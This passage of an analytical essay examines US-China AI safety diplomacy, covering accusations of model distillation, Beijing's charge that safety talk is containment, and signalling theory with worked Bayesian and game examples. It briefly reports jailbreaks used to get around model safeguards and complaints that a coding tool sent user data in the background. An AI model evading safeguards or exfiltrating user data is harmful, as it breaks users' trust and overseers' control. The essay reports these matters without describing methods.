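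This distrust crosses party lines, but senators disagree about how much it should matter. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor after the May summit that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought an AI dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property, but he did not rule out a dialogue. Andy Kim, also a Democrat, was open to talks but wanted to see the details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration's approach.

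Critics can point to several earlier disappointments. Kimmel cites slow and inadequate enforcement of Chinese commitments on trade and hacking, including a short-lived 2015 agreement against stealing commercial secrets online. When the American defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on an emergency line during the 2023 Chinese spy balloon crisis, the Chinese military did not connect the call. This is an uncomfortable precedent for the AI incident channel that the two presidents agreed to in September 2026.

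Not all of these cases involve broken promises. The *Los Angeles Times* also mentions China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage, but it could believe that even if China had kept its commitments. Some of the agreements were also badly designed. The 2015 agreement covered only theft "with the intent" of helping companies compete, and Kimmel points out that neither government trusts the other to judge intent.

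Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate twelve topics for an AI safety dialogue. They considered only two more likely than not to be feasible: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix security holes in open-source software. The former officials, who had the most experience of Beijing, were more pessimistic about nearly every topic than six people from Track II dialogues and AI safety work. Kimmel found most of the participants through professional contacts, so the ratings are weak evidence.

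China's record of keeping agreements is a reason for Washington to be careful about what it gives up in advance, but even a terrible record would not show that China is faking its fear of AI. Governments break agreements about things they care about if keeping them becomes too burdensome or if they expect the other side to cheat first.

### Copied models and smuggled chips

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, published a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models. Kratsios added on social media that they were using tens of thousands of proxies, which hide where requests come from, and jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards. The memo did not name any companies, according to Defense One (2026), or accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns,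 according to the *Los Angeles Times*.

OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek in February. Anthropic had also said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI created about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The Next Web reported Anthropic's figures alongside the memo. This evidence is fairly specific, but it comes from competitors of the accused companies, and only those competitors can see the account records.

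The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would create a public list of those responsible for such copying and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026), Moolenaar, who cosponsored the bill, said China was out to steal American models because it trailed the United States. He accused "China" of copying that the memo had attributed to entities based there.

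The most serious case came that summer, when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Bessent warned of sanctions. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had obtained advanced American chips illegally. Reuters, which reported all this, did not describe evidence for the accusation about Kimi K3, and Moonshot did not respond to its questions. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only on June 9 and then withdrew it for a time after a government order, so any copying must have been quick. That is possible with thousands of automated accounts, but it makes the missing details more important.

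The Chinese replies have mostly addressed American motives. A commentary from Fudan University described the April measures as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation" and attributed them to American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. According to Reuters, Beijing also considered retaliating by restricting foreign access to Chinese models. Analysts feared sanctions would derail the September summit, but it went ahead.

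The reply about motives has some support inside the White House. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that leading American laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition" and that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop". The laboratories do have a lot to lose, since Chinese models account for about 60 percent of American companies' use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. But a company with a commercial reason to report copying can still be right that it happened.

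If all the accusations are true, they show that Chinese companies want to catch up and are willing to break rules to do it. That is not very surprising, and it is weak evidence about whether Chinese leaders fear accidents. American companies also race each other while warning about the danger. The Chinese government and Chinese companies may want different things, and some Chinese institutions do take extreme risks seriously. Singer notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested for these risks and got results that an Anthropic founder considered similar to his own company's.

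Part of the distillation charge bears on safety, because Kratsios also claimed in his memo that the copying deliberately strips out the original models' protections. If Beijing knew of this and allowed it, its calls for safeguards would be harder to believe. However, a shortage of compute may explain some of the neglect. Industry observers told Reuters that many Chinese laboratories have too little for extensive safety training and concentrate on making their models more capable. A Chinese negotiator could cite this shortage to request looser chip controls on the grounds that they would make AI safer, which is the request McGuire had warned about.

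## Beijing's argument that American safety talk is containment

Chinese officials and analysts in turn accuse the United States, which is ahead in AI, of using safety to keep other countries behind. In March 2026 Xiao wrote that people in China widely see "a strategic intent to contain China's development" behind American talk of security.

Chinese speakers usually make only part of the case at a time. Put together, it has seven premises:

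1. American officials have said that they want the largest possible lead over China.
2. Washington stretches "national security" to cover civilian technology, and safety is the next label.
3. It leaves China out of the bodies that define safety.
4. It asks others for restraint while American companies race.
5. It seeks guardrails when its lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large.
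6. Joint testing of AI models could serve as intelligence collection.
7. American promises may not outlast the administration that makes them.

Beijing concludes that American safety talk is strategic cover for containment, meaning keeping China from catching up. Its fears about spying and broken promises would be reasons for caution even if that conclusion were false.

### Who makes the accusation

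Xi Jinping makes the accusation less bluntly than lower-ranking Chinese officials do. In a speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he said that AI must always be under human control and that governments should keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". He also asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security over that of others. He did not name the United States, and his complaint was about "national security", not safety. The official summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), includes the complaint but omits the phrase about loss of control. The omission probably means little, since the summary keeps the statement about human control.

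The Foreign Ministry is sharper when it responds to a particular American, as it did after Amodei's essay. In *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Lim (2026) thinks Beijing wants an equal say where others set the standards. Chinese diplomats have also been welcoming. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, proposed a "race to the top" on safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina.

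Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, has less authority than the ministry but more than an ordinary commentator. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes it as a frequent channel for signalling official thinking. Beijing can use the account to float a position without committing to it.

State newspapers make the accusation most strongly. Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) accused Washington of "malicious interference" in the world's technological development. Americans who treat Global Times as the voice of Beijing will overestimate how much of the argument Xi has endorsed. Scholars such as Xiao and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University help shape the debate but speak for themselves, and they tend to combine the accusation with proposals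 for cooperation.

### The Yuyuan Tantian warning

Yuyuan Tantian's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), whose title Bloomberg translated as "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease," is the most detailed version of this argument. It appeared on August 30, less than four weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. It first discusses a company's software and finishes by setting out conditions for diplomacy.

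It argues, roughly, that Anthropic's founders believe they are saving humanity, and that people who believe this find it easy to take a little more data and control from their users. As evidence, it cites complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Developers had reported that the tool sent out data in the background, and China's industry ministry had accused it of containing a security back door. Since August 14 the tool had also decided by default which of its own actions needed the user's permission. The argument continues that Washington should have set limits but retreated. It had planned to examine frontier models for 90 days before release, then cut this to 30 days and made it voluntary.

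Yuyuan Tantian notes that Anthropic lobbies the government and has given $40 million to a group concerned with AI risk, and concludes that the company is buying the power to define which models are dangerous. It argues that if one American company has that power, its competitors will always end up on the "unsafe" side. In its view, American proposals to control frontier models would therefore make China accept an order that American companies had helped to define.

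The account set two conditions for serious talks. The two countries would have to jointly separate real security threats from mere competition, and Washington would first have to show that safety rules bind its own companies, with disclosure and outside audits. The account accepted that the countries could test and restrict seriously harmful capabilities together.

The complaints about Claude Code add little to this argument, because a company could be careless with its users' data and still be right about rogue AI. The question of who defines danger is a much stronger point, and it would arise even if the software were perfect.

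Yuyuan Tantian calls Anthropic sincere in its fears and says that the company's lack of self-doubt is the greatest danger. Huang Jingyang, a scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, takes a similar view in Huxiu's *高市早苗顶回特朗普的一句话, 暴露美安全叙事最心虚的一环* (2026). He says that Amodei and Altman have always believed AI is risky and hard to control, but also that people like themselves should be in charge of it. The charge that American labs propose remedies that restrict only their rivals is easier to defend than the charge that their fears are a pretext.

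The conditions may have been partly an opening position, since the talks went ahead in September with no sign that Washington had met them. On October 1, Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* ("Picking the 'Low-Hanging Fruit' of China-US AI Cooperation," 2026) was more optimistic. It still raised the question of who would make the rules, but also proposed detailed rules for reporting AI incidents, with deadlines and consequences for governments that failed to report.

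### The wish for a lead

Washington has said openly that it wants to stay ahead. In September 2022, three weeks before the first major chip controls, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough. He said the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced chips.

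The wish to keep the lead in AI outlasted the Biden administration. In May 2026 Bessent called it "of utmost importance" in the interview about guardrails that Lawder reported. The same day, Anthropic published a policy paper urging Washington to do more to slow China's AI. In one of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and dominates the writing of AI rules, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026).

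The premise is therefore true, but officials who openly say they want the largest possible lead have little need for a cover story. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a leading foreign policy think tank, told People's Daily Online (2026) that American attempts to block trade and science win little support at home or abroad, so some Americans present Chinese AI as a security threat to get it. On this view, the cover story is meant for American voters and allied governments, not for Beijing. That is plausible, although someone who feared what China might do with very powerful AI would also want a lead and try to persuade allies.

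Fears about AI safety are older than the US-China rivalry in its present form. In 2016 Amodei, then at Google, and several colleagues published a paper on accidents in AI systems, with examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody has told it not to. Washington put the Chinese company Huawei on its export blacklist in 2019, and Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) treats that step as the symbol of the first campaign against Chinese high technology. Xiao recalls that for much of the past decade Chinese and American researchers discussed safety and ethics at the same conferences. American researchers did not invent the danger to contain China, but American officials took it up later and could have had other reasons for doing so.

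### From security to safety

Xi's phrase about overstretched security has become the usual Chinese description of American policy. Xiao (2026), in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, gives distillation as an example. American companies have used similar methods among themselves, but Washington now treats Chinese distillation as a threat. Cai warns in an article published by Fudan University that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers as security matters.

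Americans have given Chinese listeners some reason to confuse AI safety with chip controls. In August 2025 Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, complained that American lawmakers wanted "hardware kill switches" and tracking devices in AI chips. Geopolitechs reports that American experts in Track II talks have suggested that both countries build a "killing switch" into frontier models to shut down dangerous ones. The experts were probably thinking about rogue AI, but a Chinese participant who had read about the chip proposals might wonder who would control the switch.

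Civilian technology is hard to define, however, when the same model can debug a company's software and break into a bank. According to Bloomberg, Chinese officials fear that someone could use Mythos against their country, and they also ask why Anthropic denies China access to it for normal purposes. Both concerns are reasonable, but in raising them the officials concede that a commercial model can be a security matter. Beijing also applies the concept of security broadly. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed for sale to China.

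The claim that safety is the next label for containment has held up less well. Xiao describes American policy as moving from safety towards security and strategic competition. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, the former Biden official Julian Gewirtz recalls that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety when Trump returned to office. Their mockery made safety less useful as a respectable excuse for containment, and the administration could restrict China on national security grounds alone.

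The Mythos case has made Beijing's claim somewhat more plausible. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Worry about dangerous models had led the United States directly to deny technology to foreigners. But the order applied to all foreign users, and an American company lost customers because of it.

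### The San Francisco meeting

In November 2024 the United States brought the world's AI safety institutes together in San Francisco without China. These institutes work out how to test models and what counts as a dangerous result. If their methods become standard, they could influence which models governments and companies are willing to buy, so a country with models to sell has a commercial reason to want a say in developing those methods.

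One innocent explanation for the exclusion is that China did not yet have an obvious counterpart to invite. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in such settings, launched only in February 2025. But Britain had included China in the Bletchley summit a year earlier, so Washington could probably have found Chinese experts to invite if it had wanted them.

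Meanwhile, according to Gewirtz, the Biden administration "pushed hard" to put AI safety on the agenda for Biden's meetings with Xi, but Beijing was initially unreceptive. Washington apparently wanted to discuss AI's dangers with China while writing standards with friendly countries.

China's exclusion from the institutes' decisions is decent evidence that Washington wanted to control the standards, but it fits less well with the idea that safety rules were meant to hold China back. A government with that aim would want China to take part and agree to limits, because exclusion left China free to ignore whatever the institutes decided.

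Yuyuan Tantian's October article describes a less deliberate kind of exclusion. It says that the AI safety community in America and Europe is elite and rather Western-centred, with far too few Chinese participants, although its discussions of governance nearly always turn to China. This exclusion requires no official decision, so a change of policy in Washington would not fix it quickly.

### Racing while calling for restraint

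Some Chinese experts ask why a country without a basic federal AI law should lead the discussion of AI safety, according to Geopolitechs. Others argue that if Americans were truly worried, they would strengthen their own rules first instead of racing ahead. American AI companies attract similar suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June call for leading laboratories to slow down or pause came days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion.

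Racing to build AI does not show that a developer's fear of it is fake. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who expects AI to match or surpass him at his own speciality within a year. Liu writes that if he slacked off or sabotaged the work, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". An American laboratory could likewise believe that its rivals would build the same models if it stopped.

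Many American safety proposals would bind American companies first. The Americans in the Track II talks point to SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and to existing consumer protection rules. If Washington required a review before the release of every Mythos-class model, American releases would slow while Chinese developers caught up. Geopolitechs gives this as one reason Washington would then press China to adopt similar checks. Washington would be asking China to accept a burden that American companies already carried, though a Chinese critic could still call that pressure containment.

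Some Chinese observers see a longer pattern, in which Washington asks for guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Recent events don't fit this pattern well. Biden's officials sought safety talks and imposed chip controls in the same years. In early 2025, DeepSeek's success made the American lead look smaller, but the new administration ridiculed safety instead of asking for guardrails. The administration's interest in safety revived in 2026 after Mythos, an American model that China could not match.

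Even if American interest in talks rose exactly as the American lead shrank, that would not prove bad faith, because a government that cared only about safety might behave the same way. It would have little to negotiate about while its rival was too far behind to build dangerous systems. Once the rival was close, its accidents and stolen models could harm other countries too.

### Inspection as espionage

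To check that a country is keeping a promise about its AI models, inspectors may need to see the models' training data, code and weights (parameters). Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear "joint evaluations" could be used to spy on Chinese companies and on sensitive industrial or government data. Beijing would probably consider inspection of a model's inner workings unacceptable. Cai also rejects intrusive audits of weights, training data or core engineering details, though she favours sharing methods for testing models.

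Americans who support dialogue have made this fear harder to dismiss. At an Asia Society event in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talks give the United States "visibility" into China's successes and failures. Chow quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to give up the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Other former officials defended the talks as serving American security.

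Chu had left the Beijing embassy sixteen years earlier, and she was defending conversations with China, not inspections. She may also have chosen her argument to appeal to Americans who think talking to China is a waste of time. Even so, the quotation would be very useful to a Chinese security official who wanted to block joint testing.

Almost any contact between governments reveals something about both sides, and they often accept this because they learn something too. Espionage is also less of a concern with open-weight models. CAISI has already tested DeepSeek V4, and American testers need no Chinese permission to download an open model. They would need permission to see training data, unreleased models and anything else the developer keeps private, and the real dispute is over access to these. Engineers have proposed ways to check compliance while revealing less.

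Americans have the same fear, as Blumenthal's worry about stolen intellectual property shows. Even if both sides are sincere about safety, joint testing can fail if each thinks the other's intelligence services would use it to spy.

### Promises and presidents

Chinese analysts also doubt that an American president can make a promise last. Geopolitechs reports a concern that Congress or a shift in American politics could undermine an agreement, even one the president sincerely wanted. Some worry more specifically that China might accept real limits and disclose information, only for a new government in Washington to use the same arrangement as evidence that China was "non-transparent" or "non-compliant".

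The two-year gap after Geneva gives them some support. It began under Biden, but the next administration at first had no interest in ending it. But the Lima statement on nuclear weapons survived the change of president, and Trump and Xi agreed on a similar principle for military AI in Shenzhen. Neither government gives up much by accepting that principle, so it is a weak test. An agreement that slowed American companies would face more opposition.

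American unreliability is a good reason for China to avoid irreversible concessions, such as handing over information, but it is poor evidence of containment. If safety talk were part of a settled American strategy, successive presidents would probably keep it up, but Trump initially dropped it.

### What Beijing gains from the charge

Beijing benefits from accusing Washington of containment whether or not the accusation is true. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, an article for the national security publication War on the Rocks, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that China has won diplomatic ground in developing countries by presenting itself as a provider of public goods. They expect the spread of its approach to help Chinese AI companies export and to raise costs for American ones. China's offer looks more generous if the United States seems to be hoarding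 the technology. In his July speech, Xi complained about overstretched security and also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years.

The charge can also help Chinese officials avoid awkward questions. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. An official who would rather not discuss the other five can talk about American motives instead. And if Beijing does not want a slowdown anyway, calling the proposal containment is more attractive than admitting that it wants to race. Before the September summit, SCSP reports, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

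If Chinese officials convince their own public that safety talk is a trap, they will find it harder to defend the incident channel they have just agreed to. Chinese institutions also treat the danger as real. CICIR, whose scholar Li accuses Americans of overstretching security, published an essay in May warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. In September, Xiao (2026) wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the two countries were beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety.

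Many Chinese people probably hold the suspicion sincerely, even though it is useful to their government. Liu, the DeepSeek engineer, wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone, openly and cheaply, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. He works for a competitor, but he had no concession to win from Washington. He was writing in Chinese on a personal blog, and in the same post he cut short a remark about communism in case the censors objected.

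## What words and actions can prove about motives

Governments rarely have as little to gain from their words as Liu had from his blog post. A government that tells a rival it fears AI usually wants something from that rival, and the rival knows this. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in wars and markets. Their results help show how much a speech or a concession should change anyone's mind.

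### Cheap talk

Cheap talk means statements that speakers can make without giving anything up or committing to anything. Xi said in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control, but he could have said this whether or not he meant it. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo gives the usual reason for ignoring such talk, which is that benign and malign governments can engage in it equally easily.

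That reason is a little too strong, as Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows a fact and a receiver has to act on what the sender says. Suppose the imaginary country Birch knows how dangerous a new AI technique is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and its rival Alder must decide how strongly to respond. Birch always wants a response 10 points stronger than Alder would choose if it knew the truth. Alder can't believe an exact figure, because Birch would inflate it, but it can believe a vague one. If every level of danger is equally likely, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred response, Birch can credibly report only whether the danger is above or below 30. If Birch wanted a response 25 or more points stronger than Alder's choice, Alder could learn nothing from its messages.

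Talk is more informative when the two sides want similar things. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a sender can reveal everything when the two sides' interests are identical, but its messages carry no information when those interests are directly opposed.

Washington and Beijing can learn more from each other's statements on subjects where their interests align. Neither wants criminals to steal from its banks, so if Beijing warned that a particular open-weight model could help them do it, Washington would have some reason to believe the warning without proof. Their interests are much more opposed on who should slow down AI development, so if one government says a proposed slowdown would be fair to both, the other has very little reason to believe it.

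Harsh words can be evidence of motives even when no action backs them. Trager (2024) points out in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat may damage the whole relationship between two states, so a government that cares little about the issue has a reason not to make one. When an American official said before the Geneva talks that technology controls were not up for negotiation, the remark risked spoiling the meeting, so the official probably meant it. Friendly words carry no such risk. By this reasoning, a Chinese accusation of containment is better evidence of what Chinese officials think than a Chinese promise to cooperate, although Beijing also has other uses for the accusation.

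Some scholars have tried to infer China's motives from a large body of its public statements. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, drew on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, and concluded that China is a status quo power with limited aims. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* defends this kind of work, and argues that people who dismiss China's repeated statements as propaganda are discarding half the evidence. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, objected that counting words misses Beijing's euphemisms for the United States, and that Beijing has taken more risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its stated goals have stayed the same. The first objection applies to Xi's Shanghai speech, where a search for "United States" would miss his complaint about overstretched national security, which most listeners would have taken to be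 about Washington.

### Actions that are hard to fake

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, an actor can send signals easily, while an index is behaviour that takes too much sacrifice to fake or is too much a part of what the actor is. An AI laboratory's safety pledge is a signal, while how it divides scarce compute between safety tests and the next, more capable model is an index of its priorities, particularly if it did not expect outsiders to see the figures. Once outsiders start watching an index, the laboratory has a reason to manipulate it.

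Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, divided costly signals into two types. Leaders sink costs when they incur them at the start, whatever happens later, as when they mobilise troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to be punished, typically by voters, only if they break their word. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case.

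Anthropic gave up sales in April 2026 when it held its Mythos model back from general release. But it also published a 244-page report on the model, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes, and got a lot of publicity for having a model too powerful to sell. The net cost is therefore hard to judge.

The pledge by Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI could constrain them only weakly, because its terms are too vague for anyone to be sure of a breach, let alone punish one.

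Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that tying hands also works less well for reassuring a rival than for threatening one. Voters may punish a president for backing down from a threat, but many will not mind if he or she breaks a promise to an adversary. And most reassuring steps weaken even an honest government. If Alder slowed its AI work to calm Birch, it would lose ground to every other country as well.

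Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that governments that distrust each other can reassure one another if trustworthy governments will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the fuller model from Kydd's 2005 book. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. The model has two governments deal with each other twice, usually over something small and then over something larger. Both types of government lose equally when the other side exploits their cooperation, but only an untrustworthy government gains by exploiting the other side. The first step can therefore always be set at a size where a trustworthy government will take the risk and an untrustworthy one would rather cheat at once.

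The size of the first step matters a lot. Exchanging reports of AI accidents is probably too small, because a government that planned to cheat later could join in while giving up almost nothing. Opening every unreleased model to the rival's inspectors is too large, because even a trustworthy government would refuse. Letting the other country's experts test a single model before its release might be about right. When Yoder and Haynes had students play Kydd's game for money, his mechanism worked, though more weakly than he had predicted.

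### When a costly act separates the sincere from the strategic

A separating signal is an act that sincere governments take and strategic governments do not. A strategic government must lose more by taking it than it would gain from being believed, while a sincere government must still come out ahead.

Suppose Alder will loosen its chip controls if it believes Birch is sincere, and that the chips are worth 10 units to Birch whether or not it is. Birch can offer to hold back its next model until foreign testers have passed it. A strategic Birch would lose 12 units from the delay and exposure, while a sincere Birch would lose only 6 on balance because it wanted thorough tests anyway. After counting the chips, a sincere Birch gains 4 units by making the offer and a strategic Birch loses 2. Only a sincere Birch would therefore make the offer, so Alder can infer from it that Birch is sincere.

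Now suppose Alder tries to encourage Birch by promising more chips, worth 15 units. A strategic Birch would have a net gain of 3 units, so it makes the offer too and Alder learns nothing. This complicates the case for a chips-for-safety deal, in which Washington would ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The more Washington offers, the less it can learn about China's motives from a Chinese acceptance. The deal might still be worth making if the commitments themselves reduced the danger.

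A large sacrifice isn't necessarily a good signal either. Yoder stresses that a signal has to hurt a dishonest sender but need not hurt an honest one. If a sincere Birch had stood to lose 11 units from the tests, it would have refused the original bargain, and Alder might have wrongly taken the refusal as proof of bad faith.

### How far the evidence should move a belief

Real acts seldom distinguish the two types perfectly, so an analyst has to work with probabilities. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

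Take an American analyst who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing is sincere about AI safety and a 70 percent chance that it is strategic. (All the figures here are invented.) A Chinese leader gives a speech about the dangers of AI. The analyst thinks a sincere government would give such a speech with probability 0.95 and a strategic one with probability 0.90. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Beijing is sincere is now

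(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 ÷ 0.915, or about 31 percent.

The speech changes the analyst's estimate of the government's sincerity by one percentage point. An act that requires sacrifice, and that a sincere government would carry out with probability 0.40 and a strategic one with probability 0.05, changes the estimate far more.

| What the analyst sees | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sincerity afterwards |
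|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 31% |
| No speech | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 18% |
| Costly act | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.00 | 77% |
| No costly act | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 21% |

If a government does not make a major sacrifice for safety, the chance that it is sincere falls only to 21 percent, because most sincere governments would not have made one either. Refusing to make such a sacrifice is therefore fairly weak evidence of bad faith. Refusing even to say that it cares about safety is stronger evidence, because nearly every government says so.

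When officials repeat an approved phrase, many speeches are not much stronger evidence than one, because they are not independent. Ten independent speeches, each with the same likelihood ratio, would raise the analyst's estimate from 30 to about 42 percent, but ten that repeat the phrase would raise it to closer to 31 percent.

Two analysts can also reasonably keep disagreeing after seeing the same act. An analyst who began at 5 percent would be at about 30 percent after the costly act, which is where the first analyst started. The two may also disagree about the probabilities in the table, and people's biases about rivals make such disagreements worse.

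### Adding mixed motives

Suppose the analyst now splits the 70 percent chance of a strategic government into a 30 percent chance of mixed motives and a 40 percent chance of pretext. A government with mixed motives would carry out the costly act with probability 0.35, nearly as often as a sincere one.

After the act, the chance of pretext falls from 40 percent to 8, while full sincerity rises from 30 percent to 49 and mixed motives from 30 to 43. The analyst can now be fairly sure that Beijing is not just pretending, but still can't easily tell sincerity from mixed motives. More acts of the same kind would not help much. The analyst needs to see whether Beijing would accept something that a government with mixed motives would probably refuse, such as a freeze that prolonged its disadvantage.

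Yoder describes the related difficulty that one action can serve several aims. China's claims in the South China Sea might be about natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States cares far more about some of these than others. Similarly, a Chinese rule requiring companies to test their models before release might be meant to prevent accidents, enforce censorship, or both. A government that wants to reassure a rival also has a reason to describe its motives in whatever way the rival will like best.

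### How much trust cooperation needs

Washington can cooperate without being certain of Beijing's motives, and a simple game shows how sure it would need to be. Suppose each country can either restrain its AI development or race. A country gets 4 if both show restraint, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone shows restraint. These payoffs describe a country that fears AI enough to prefer mutual restraint to winning, whereas a strategic rival always races.

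If the rival is sincere with probability p, and a sincere rival shows restraint, then restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above one half. The analyst's estimate of 31 percent after the speech is well below that threshold. The estimate of 77 percent after the costly act, in the version with only two types, is high enough to favor restraint.

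The threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be exploited. If that outcome is worth −4 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice only above 83 percent, and the same costly act is no longer enough. Verification, meaning ways of checking that a party keeps an agreement, can lower the threshold by limiting what a cheat would gain or the victim would lose. A sincere rival faces the same calculation and will race if it doubts Washington enough, so both sides have to be above their thresholds at once.

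A government does not need pure motives to be a good partner. It only needs to prefer mutual restraint to exploiting the other side. After the costly act, the analyst in the earlier example sees a 49 percent chance that the other government is sincere and a 43 percent chance that its motives are mixed. Whether to cooperate depends on how governments with mixed motives would behave, which the act does not reveal. The chance of meeting restraint is 49 percent, just below the threshold for cooperating, if all of them would exploit their partner, and 92 percent if none would.

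### Signals that governments could send about AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies this theory to AI. Its examples of tied hands include public commitments to test models, and its examples of sunk costs include licensing rules and testing facilities. It also covers two other types of cost. Installment costs fall due in the future, as with continuing checks on AI systems or tools that account for the chips in a data centre. A government pays reducible costs at the start but can recover them later, depending on how it behaves, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

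Several of these would be weak signals, because a government or company might want them anyway. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes this point about research on getting models to follow their developers' instructions. Such research also improves products, so its value as a signal depends on how much a developer would have spent on it by default.

CSET warned that signals about "democratic AI" may offend partners who don't share American values and expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy. It also warned that companies, which do much of the signalling, may have different interests from their government. Messages from companies and governments are more credible when they agree, and Amodei's and Trump's did not agree in September 2026.

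*Demonstrating Restraint* is more pessimistic about costly signals in its hardest case, where the United States must convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it overwhelming power. An aggressive America would gain more from being believed than a restrained one, since it could go on to dominate everyone. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained America would accept, so no signal of that type could distinguish the two.

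Tying its hands could work for the United States if the penalty for breaking its promise were at least as large as the gains from domination. But then even an aggressive America would keep the promise, so its adversaries would be safe without learning anything about its motives. Such a large penalty would be hard to find. One suggestion in the paper is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that it would lose them if it attacked.

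Even then the signal might not last. A sum that matters today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made vastly richer, and the officials who sent the signal may leave office or change their minds. Yoder finds a similar problem with any rising state. While it is weak it has good reasons to cooperate whatever its aims, so its conduct is weak evidence of what it will do once it is strong. This is one reason Americans struggled to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. Both countries have this problem in AI, since China might catch up and the United States might pull far ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests, however, that several modest signals might be enough to keep adversaries from taking drastic action when they are unsure that overwhelming power is possible at all.

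### Can anyone know a great power's intentions?

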